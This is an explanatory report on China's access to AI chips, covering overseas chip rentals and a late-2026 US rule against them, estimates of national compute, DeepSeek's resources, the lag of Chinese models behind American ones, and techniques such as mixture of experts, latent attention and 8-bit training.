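In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip, for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Chinese customers typically sign for five to seven years, and over five years the price would be about $1.80 per chip per hour. DeepSeek's V3 paper assumed $2 an hour for an H800, which is less than half as fast as a B200. If the deal runs for at least five years, Tencent is paying no obvious premium for being Chinese.

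Most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reports that contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that Chinese companies avoid data centres in the United States because Washington has more power to collect intelligence there.

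The overseas chips are probably suitable for large training runs, although ChinaTalk argues that network delays probably make them unsuitable. In training, the chips need fast links to each other, but the engineers can be on another continent. A reader made this point in a comment on ChinaTalk's article and named China's restrictions on sending user data abroad as a bigger obstacle. People who work in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese firms train abroad and run inference at home, and Carnegie believes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said Moonshot had trained its models in Thailand on a cluster of GB300s, another of Nvidia's newest chips.

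King's lower bound for the computing power that Chinese customers rent is 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on deals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. She then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't run clouds, and what the leading American labs use, which left about 9 million. Chinese customers would reach that figure only if they rented everything available for rent worldwide. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

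Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. ChinaTalk's numbers imply 36%, and an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress gives about 24%, according to 정. Both put the rented amount at about a million H100-equivalents, but the Institute for Progress's share is lower because it is for the end of 2026, by which time the institute expected China to have many more chips of other kinds.

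Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that China's rented computing power would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. China's total, including rented chips, would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. If the rule ended all renting and nothing else in the projection changed, China would have 6 million at the end of 2027, which is 30% more than a year earlier instead of 91% more. Chinese companies would also lose some of the best training chips they can use.

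The rule may be less effective than that, because BIS can grant licences, but investors and suppliers have already reacted. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Alibaba's chief executive said the company could scale back its long-term target for data centres. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Financial Times. Damac, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

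### China's share of the world's compute

Analysts estimate national totals mainly from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a database that draws on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. In the simplest case, analysts divide a chipmaker's revenue from a chip by the chip's price to get the number sold, then use the chip's speed to convert that number into H100-equivalents. Sales data give little information about who has the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists the largest American owners separately but treats Chinese customers as a single group.

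Nvidia's billing figures are a poor guide to where its chips are. The company bills customers in Singapore for about 22% of its revenue, according to Caijing, but more than 99% of that equipment goes elsewhere. Epoch AI therefore uses customs records and data on Chinese production to track chips between countries. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

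| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips located in each country, since 2022 | China about 10%, US 72% |
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips in 2024 | China about 15%, US about 75% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus rented ones, against world sales | China about 14% |
| Rhodium Group | US stock against all that Chinese firms can use, in 2027 | US 6 times China, or 12 times if enforcement is strict |
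| Institute for Progress | Compute for training | US about 16 times China |

These estimates are closer than they look. ChinaTalk's 14% includes rented chips. Without them, China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world's 20 million, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 15% for 2024 and expected the share to stay about the same until 2027. Epoch AI's lower figure suggests that China's share has fallen since 2024, although the two methods differ too much to be sure. Rhodium's ratios include rented computing power on the Chinese side, so strict enforcement could double the gap within a year. The sixteenfold lead, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) takes from coverage of the Institute for Progress report, is for training alone, so it isn't comparable with the other figures.

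It is also possible to start from what the computers do. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino calculated how many chips China would need to train its models and serve its users. He reached a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, of which a training cluster of about 128,000 was one part. Many chips sit idle or are in transit at any time, so he assumed that the country uses 20% of its stock on average:

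558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

Zakaria independently reached the same total. But the match depends on Corvino's 20% figure, which came from conversations and from the range others commonly propose. At 40% the total would be 1.4 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

An official Chinese figure may be the better check. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations a second). If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

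The gap between China and the United States looks much smaller in data-centre capacity than in AI compute. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the United States, so China has about 43% as much. They note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. A gigawatt can power old servers as well as new AI chips, and the newest American chips do more work per watt, so China's AI compute can be a much smaller fraction of America's than its data-centre capacity is. Buildings and electricity do not seem to be holding China back.

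Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the American developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division at the end of 2025. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese companies combined. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, which is consistent with the figures above if one counts only the chips inside China.

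### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek's own statements support a fairly small total of about 5,200 H100-equivalents. High-Flyer openly said it had 10,000 A100s, and the V3 paper says the model was trained on 2,048 H800s. The final training run took 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. DeepSeek surely had more, because a lab does not use every chip it owns for one run.

When DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous in January 2025, outsiders gave much higher figures for its chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, also put the total at about 50,000, but it counted Hopper chips of all kinds. It guessed that about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s and the rest were H20s. Neither Wang nor SemiAnalysis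 published records that would confirm these figures.

The two estimates describe very different companies, though people often treat the guesses as one. Thirty thousand H20s can do only as much arithmetic as 4,500 H100s, so SemiAnalysis's estimate comes to about 27,600 H100-equivalents with the A100s included, a little over half of Wang's. Most of the chips in it were also legal to buy, including all the H800s and H20s if DeepSeek bought them while sales were allowed. DeepSeek could not have bought the 10,000 H100s legally, but it could have rented them abroad.

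The AI Futures Project credits DeepSeek's success to a large purchase of chips just before the controls took effect, and contrasts the popular story of a $6 million model with a "real cost" of about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek's A100s and H800s fit that account, but its H20s do not, since Nvidia designed them only after the rules had tightened twice. The $6 million is the rental value of the chips for V3's final training run, while the $1.6 billion is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what all the company's servers cost.

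Even on the highest guess, DeepSeek was short of chips by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. DeepSeek would have had 13% of that if Wang was right, 7% if SemiAnalysis was right, and just over 1% if it owned only the chips it has acknowledged. Which figure is correct still matters a great deal for judging whether DeepSeek broke the rules and how efficient its engineers are.

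### Who owns and who rents

The large platforms own most of the chips they use in China, even where they lease the buildings, but they rent the chips they use abroad. According to Everlyn and colleagues, the biggest tenant among them leases a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. They describe it as a company that doesn't file American annual reports, which suggests ByteDance. The November rule therefore takes away some of the platforms' best training chips but leaves them with large stocks at home, which they can reassign or rent out.

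Most specialist labs have no such reserve. DeepSeek is the exception, thanks to High-Flyer. MiniMax rents from Alibaba. Moonshot trained in Thailand, if Kratsios is right. Renting lets a young company avoid paying for hardware up front, but the owners of scarce chips prefer customers who can commit to years of payments. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s alone cost an amount equal to three quarters of the $1.6 billion MiniMax has set aside for computing and model development.

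## What a smaller supply of chips does to training

A lab with few chips can train almost any model that fits in the chips' combined memory, but training takes longer. After some months, continuing a run is no longer worthwhile, because rivals have released something better and the lab needs its chips for other work. A model is therefore limited in practice by how much computation the lab's chips can do in those few months.

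### From chip-hours to a model

Researchers usually estimate that arithmetic with the six-operation rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. The chips first use each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. They then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with all the earlier ones in a long text.

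DeepSeek's V3 makes a good worked example because DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all the numbers. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3 in its database of models, though it probably started from much the same formula.

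The main stage of training DeepSeek's model took 2,664,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Teaching the model to handle longer inputs took another 119,000, and the last stage, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took only 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2,788,000 chip-hours would cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek says the figure excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data.

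These figures work out to about 343 trillion useful operations a second for each H800 in the main stage, roughly a third of the chip's peak speed at 16 bits. Much of the arithmetic in V3's training used 8 bits, at which the chip's theoretical peak is twice as high, so the share of the attainable peak was lower. The chips spent the rest of the time moving data and waiting for other chips.

### A model with 800 billion active parameters

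Liang said at a July 2026 investor meeting that the largest models today have roughly 800 billion active parameters, according to unconfirmed minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. American labs keep the sizes of their best models secret, so the figure is a competitor's estimate. DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, according to the same minutes.

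The time those chips would need to train a model of that size depends mostly on how much text the model learns from. The table scales up V3's chip-hours, first with the same number of tokens and then with the tokens increased in proportion to the parameters.

| | V3 | 800 billion, same tokens | 800 billion, tokens in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 320 trillion |
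| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Compared with V3 | 1 | 22 times | 470 times |
| H800-hours | 2.8 million | 60 million | 1.3 billion |
| Time on 20,000 H800s | 6 days | about 125 days | 7.4 years |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $121 million | $2.6 billion |
| H800s needed to finish in 90 days | 1,300 | 28,000 | 603,000 |

DeepSeek could train the first version of the large model if it could spare all its chips for four months, but 20,000 chips are far too few to train the second.

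A sensible training plan would probably fall between the two. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best model for a fixed amount of compute, which would mean 16 trillion tokens here. But their models used every parameter for every token, and labs now usually train for longer than that because a smaller model with more training takes less compute to run afterwards. V3 had 400 tokens per active parameter. Training the 800-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, the number Z.ai used for GLM-5.3-Flash, would take 20,000 H800s eight and a half months.

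Epoch AI's estimates for two actual American models also lie in or near this range, though it labels both estimates speculative. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, just below the first version, and that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, a third of the second.

The calculation assumes that a much larger model would use each chip as efficiently as V3 did. That is probably optimistic for H800s, which have slowed links, because more chips have to exchange more data and breakdowns become more frequent. Newer chips and better methods would shorten the run. The calculation also assumes a final training stage as small as V3's, whereas labs now use much more computing to let a model practise long tasks. The term "H-series" in the minutes is also vague. If it refers to 20,000 H20s, which have 15% of an H800's arithmetic speed, even the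 run with the same number of tokens would take 2.3 years.

Memory sets a separate minimum on the number of chips. If the large model had V3's ratio of total to active parameters, it would have about 14.5 trillion total parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the data stored for them during training would fill the memory of 2,900 H800s, so the 2,048 chips that trained V3 could not have held it.

The $2.6 billion cost in the table assumes that the lab can find enough chips to rent at $2 an hour. That cost is modest next to the sums that investors put into Chinese labs in 2026, but a lab could have the money and still not find the chips. To finish in 90 days, it would need 603,000 H800s, about as many chips as the stock of H200s that was reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion before buildings and electricity, though the lab could use them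 again afterwards.

OpenAI could have run the same 1.3 billion chip-hours in about four months with a quarter of the computing power it had at the end of 2025.

### Fewer experiments

Final training runs use only a small part of a lab's research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research computing with the likely cost of the final runs for the models they released. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that the companies never released.

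The totals for the two Chinese labs are solid because they come from documents the labs filed before listing in Hong Kong, although Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns. The cost of the final runs is much less certain, because Denain and Wu had to guess the price of a chip-hour and how busy the chips were. Their estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training cost, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Still, final runs would remain a minority of the total at all three companies under any plausible guess.

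If V3's $5.6 million final run made up a similar share of DeepSeek's spending on research computing, that spending was between $25 million and $58 million.

Experiments use so much compute because ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one. Researchers test a change at a small scale and, if it looks promising, at several larger scales before using it in a full run. Suppose the last test before the same-token run in the table uses 1% of that run's compute, or about 600,000 chip-hours. With 20,000 H800s, a lab could do 24 such tests in a month if it did nothing else. OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 2,000 in the same time. The lab with fewer chips has to drop ideas much earlier and on weaker evidence, and a wrong choice in the final run wastes four months of its entire capacity.

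Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests, however, that scarcity may push labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a richer lab sticks to familiar methods because a failed giant run would be so expensive. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that this is enough to make up for having fewer chips. Some of the most valuable ideas, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, bring larger gains at larger scale, so a lab that can only run small tests may underrate them. Most of the big advances in language models so far came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

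If a lab that is behind could skip experiments by copying what worked for others, final training runs should take up a larger share of its research computing. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is about the same. Leaving out the final runs of its video models would lower MiniMax's share to around 12%, although that figure is too low because the total still includes the video experiments. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but both Chinese labs spent several times more on other research computing than on final runs, so copying had not made experiments unnecessary.

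### How far behind the models are

The most systematic comparison of American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into a single number. From 2023 to December 2025, an American model always held the top score. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The lag is the time between an American model's release and the first Chinese model that matches it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 144.6 in March 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, four months later. The uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so the lag for any one pair of models could easily be off by months, and the average across pairs is more reliable.

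Several groups have published newer measurements since then, each comparing slightly different things. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV. (Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. American companies keep most of their best models closed.)

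| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models against the closed frontier, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | The same, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
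| Epoch AI | All open-weight against closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, made the gap look smaller still. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of web-page coding by the evaluator Arena. The blogger Zvi, however, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was six months behind overall, and at least four months behind. He noted that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, a setting at which the model typically writes far more text than its American rivals before it answers.

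The lag also depends on the task. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, found K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks such as writing exploits. According to The Decoder, CAISI's records of these skills since early 2025 show Chinese models improving steadily but always staying behind American ones.

Chinese labs may be no closer to the frontier in 2026 when the gap is measured in points on the index, even though their lag appears to have shrunk by three months. The frontier rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a seven-month lag equaled about 8 points. Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, which Epoch AI also equates with 8 points. If these figures are comparable, the leaders have sped up and the followers have kept pace,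 about 8 points behind. They are only roughly comparable, because the seven-month lag is between countries and the four-month lag is between open and closed models.

### Why the lag is only months

American labs have far more computing power than Chinese labs' lag of a few months would suggest. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, by Epoch AI's count.

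Part of the explanation is that the frontier grows exponentially, so a lab with a tenth of the compute is behind by the time the frontier takes to grow tenfold. Suppose that the leaders' training runs grow fourfold each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Both rates are assumptions, but forecasters commonly use numbers of this size. Together they move the frontier twelvefold a year, so a lab with a tenth of the compute and the same methods is 11 months behind. A lab with a hundredth of the compute is 22 months behind, only twice as long. If the lab with a tenth of the compute also learns enough from the leaders to get three times as much from each chip, its lag falls to about six months, which is close to the lag measured in the tests.

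This also explains how the lag can stay constant while the absolute difference in chips becomes enormous. The lag changes only if the ratio of chip supplies changes.

A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much one lab can put into one training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can still train competitive models with its much smaller total because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train such models. The shortage has more effect on how widely China can deploy AI, how many approaches its researchers can try and how many strong companies it can support, none of which benchmarks measure.

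Compute is also a fairly loose predictor of how good a model is. The March 2025 version of V3 used about a sixth as much compute as the original GPT-4, released two years earlier, but scored 136.5 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-4's 125.8. xAI's Grok 3, released a month before that version of V3, used an estimated hundred times as much compute as V3 and scored 138.7. Grok 3 is an extreme case, since Epoch AI thinks xAI's models are inefficient for their size, but the comparison shows how much a lab can lose or gain through its methods.

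Followers can close some of the gap by learning from the leaders, and Epoch AI describes how quickly this knowledge spreads. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a tenth as many as o1, though the o1 figure is a guess.

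But American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too. Even a lab that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Epoch AI concludes that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the only method that clearly favours the lab that is behind. It probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it.

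The measured lags don't show the effect of export controls, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. American labs already led before the controls began in October 2022, and they have had more money throughout.

The lag could grow if the compute ratio grows. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and labs with more chips can also run more AI systems to speed up their own research. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* notes that training grew from using two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and says controls could have more effect if this growth continues. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may already be widening.

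### The delays of late 2026

The November rule on renting chips abroad is the closest thing to an experiment, because it could remove, on a known date, many of the chips that Chinese labs prefer for training. All the lags above predate the rule. Within days of its announcement, companies and insiders began to talk about delays.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but now aims for the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This comes from unnamed insiders in reports by Reuters and The Information, which *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises. Insiders also say that if Moonshot lost all access to foreign computing power, the time between its top models could grow from six months to 12 or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January.

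The threat to Moonshot is plausible because Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for developing K3. The link between the rule and Z.ai's first postponement is weaker. A model due in November must have been nearly finished when the rule took effect on the 19th, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. Suppliers may have reduced access sooner, but ordinary technical trouble could also delay a model by a month. American companies are also trying to stop rivals from distilling their models, which is a second obstacle for both labs.

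Tencent's statement carries more weight because named executives made it, on a call with investors on 18 November. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Everyone would have less advanced compute, however early they had started to lease or build capacity abroad. Lau expected the next version of the Hunyuan model to take longer but gave no date.

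Tencent's James Mitchell said the company could still run existing models very efficiently with a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the call. Tencent expects no immediate effect on inference or on its cloud revenue. It is also withdrawing from some computing contracts it had already paid for, so it may get some of the money back. For these contracts at least, Tencent was like Lab A, which has the money but can't get the chips. Lau thinks the delay will be temporary because Chinese suppliers will catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

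Alibaba was more cautious, saying on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. It had launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, earlier that week and did not announce a delay to the next one.

| Company | Earlier pace or plan | Expectation after the rule | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 in November 2026 | End of 2026, possibly 2027 | First delay has happened; the rest is a forecast by insiders |
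| Moonshot | A top model every six months | Every 12 months or more without foreign compute | Conditional forecast by insiders |
| Tencent | A major Hunyuan version about every two months | Longer, with no date | Forecast by the company's president |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max launched in November 2026 | Possible effect on data centres abroad | Company still assessing |

Only Z.ai had missed a planned date by early December, and the rule may not have been the cause. The companies also have a reason to talk about the damage, since BIS is taking comments on the rule until January. But Tencent had little to gain from telling its shareholders that its next model would be late.

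Tencent's Hunyuan models should provide the first clear test. Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in late April, the finished version in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the finished Hy4 on 4 November. At that pace the next version would be due in early January 2027, whereas Moonshot's forecast can't be checked until mid-2027.

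## Techniques that save computing power

A lab that can't get more chips can try to reduce the number it needs. Some methods reduce arithmetic, while others reduce memory use or the time chips spend waiting for data, so the combined saving isn't simply the product of the individual savings. DeepSeek has published its methods in enough detail to examine each one separately.

### Mixture of experts

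A "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of that work by splitting large parts of the network into many small sub-networks, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. A router scores the experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores. In most layers of DeepSeek's V3, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one more that processes every token, so only a small share of V3's parameters is active at a time.

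*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, and that V3 is at least as good. DeepSeek's own engineers, including Liang, wrote the paper, and the comparison does not separate the effect of V3's design from the effects of other differences between the two models, such as the training data.

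The saving can be wasted if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the chips holding those experts fall behind while the others sit idle. Labs usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 relies mainly on a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

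Newer models activate an even smaller share of their parameters:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
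| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

Moonshot AI's K3 model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The company's paper, *Kimi K3* (2026), estimates that this design, together with better data and training methods, makes K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2 was a year earlier. That is a little below the threefold yearly gain that forecasters often assume.

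But every expert has to stay in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. Even at 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 H100s. Moonshot recommends running it on systems of at least 64 linked chips. Saving arithmetic this way requires more memory and faster links, which Chinese labs are also short of.

### Latent attention

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. For every token, each layer computes a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. To avoid recomputing these for each new token, the chips store them in a cache. The cache grows with the conversation, and every user needs a separate one.

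DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention makes the cache smaller. An ordinary model has many attention "heads" working in parallel, and stores keys and values for each head or small group of heads. V3 stores one short list of numbers per layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. The model learns during training how to compress them with little loss. Each list has 576 numbers, including 64 that record the token's position, and V3 has 61 layers:

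61 × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B needs 516,096 bytes per token, more than seven times as much as V3. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up 7 gigabytes with V3's design and 52 with Llama's. If an H800 used all 80 gigabytes of its memory for these conversations, it could hold 11 with V3's design but only one with Llama's. Holding more conversations lets the chip use each read of the model's parameters for more users, so it produces more text.

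DeepSeek introduced the method in V2. It charged 1 yuan per million tokens for that model, about a seventh of the cost of running the much smaller Llama 3 70B, according to a July 2024 interview with Liang that ChinaTalk translated. Liang said the price still left a small profit, which suggests the saving was real.

V3 also predicts the token after the next one and then checks the guess. Zhao and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of these guesses were right, which made generation 1.8 times as fast for the user. The technique slightly reduced the total amount of text the chips could produce, though, so it does little for a lab short of chips.

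### Sparse attention

Even with a smaller cache, ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

V3.2, from December 2025, has a small extra network that estimates how relevant each earlier token is, using little computation. The full calculation then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is less than 2% of the text at the end of a 128,000-token document. The total saving is smaller than this suggests, because the extra network still has to score every earlier token.

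DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model. It first trained the small network on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate full attention, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, equal to about 6% of V3's original training text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports no substantial loss of performance. On one independent test with long documents, the first version with sparse attention scored four points higher than its predecessor.

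V4 also merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens before choosing among them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with an input of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. Moonshot took a different approach with K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found from the model's published configuration that 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text, and only the other 24 have a cache that grows as the text gets longer.

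*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cuts the growing part of the cache to 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of V3's, so a million tokens take up 0.9 gigabytes. The model also activates only 8 billion parameters for each token of input, half as many as for each token it generates. This suits AI agents, which read long files and search results and produce comparatively little text.

DeepSeek rates the base version of V4.1-Flash about level with V4-Pro's. The six-operation rule gives a rough idea of what each took to train:

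V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

V4.1-Flash: 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If DeepSeek's own tests are reliable, it reached the same level of performance a few months later with less than half the computation. It attributes part of this improvement to better training data.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Labs have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers takes half the memory and, in theory, doubles the H800's speed. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, and rounding errors can spoil a training run. A single unusually large number makes these errors worse, because the scale has to expand to fit it and the smaller numbers lose precision. DeepSeek therefore uses a separate scale for each small group of numbers, often only 128, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group.

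Adding up the results also introduces errors, because an H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it multiplies 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this, DeepSeek's software moves the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also keeps sensitive steps, including attention and the router, at 16 bits or more, so 8-bit arithmetic makes a whole run less than twice as fast.

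DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

By 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot were storing many parameters at 4 bits. In DeepSeek's V4, this saves memory but not time, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers.

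### Working around the H800's slow links

The H800's slowed links carry 200 gigabytes a second in each direction between chips in the same server. V3's cluster had eight chips per server, and each chip could send another 50 gigabytes a second to other servers.

Developers often train large models by splitting each multiplication among several chips, which then have to exchange results within every layer. DeepSeek avoided this in training because the H800's links were too slow, and instead put different layers and experts on different chips. The chips then had to send each token to its eight experts, which could be in eight different servers, and send the results back. Without further changes, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

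DeepSeek changed both the model and the software to reduce traffic between servers. For each token, V3's router can choose experts on at most four servers. The sending chip transmits one copy of the token to each of those servers, where faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. In the worst case, four copies cross the slower network between servers instead of eight.

The scheduling method, DualPipe, lets a chip calculate with one batch of text while the data for another batch are in transit. It also feeds batches into the chain of layers from both ends, which leaves fewer chips idle. DeepSeek reports that almost all the communication now happens during calculation. If communication takes as long as calculation, overlapping the two could, at most, double the speed of training. However, up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units have to manage data traffic instead of doing the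 model's arithmetic.

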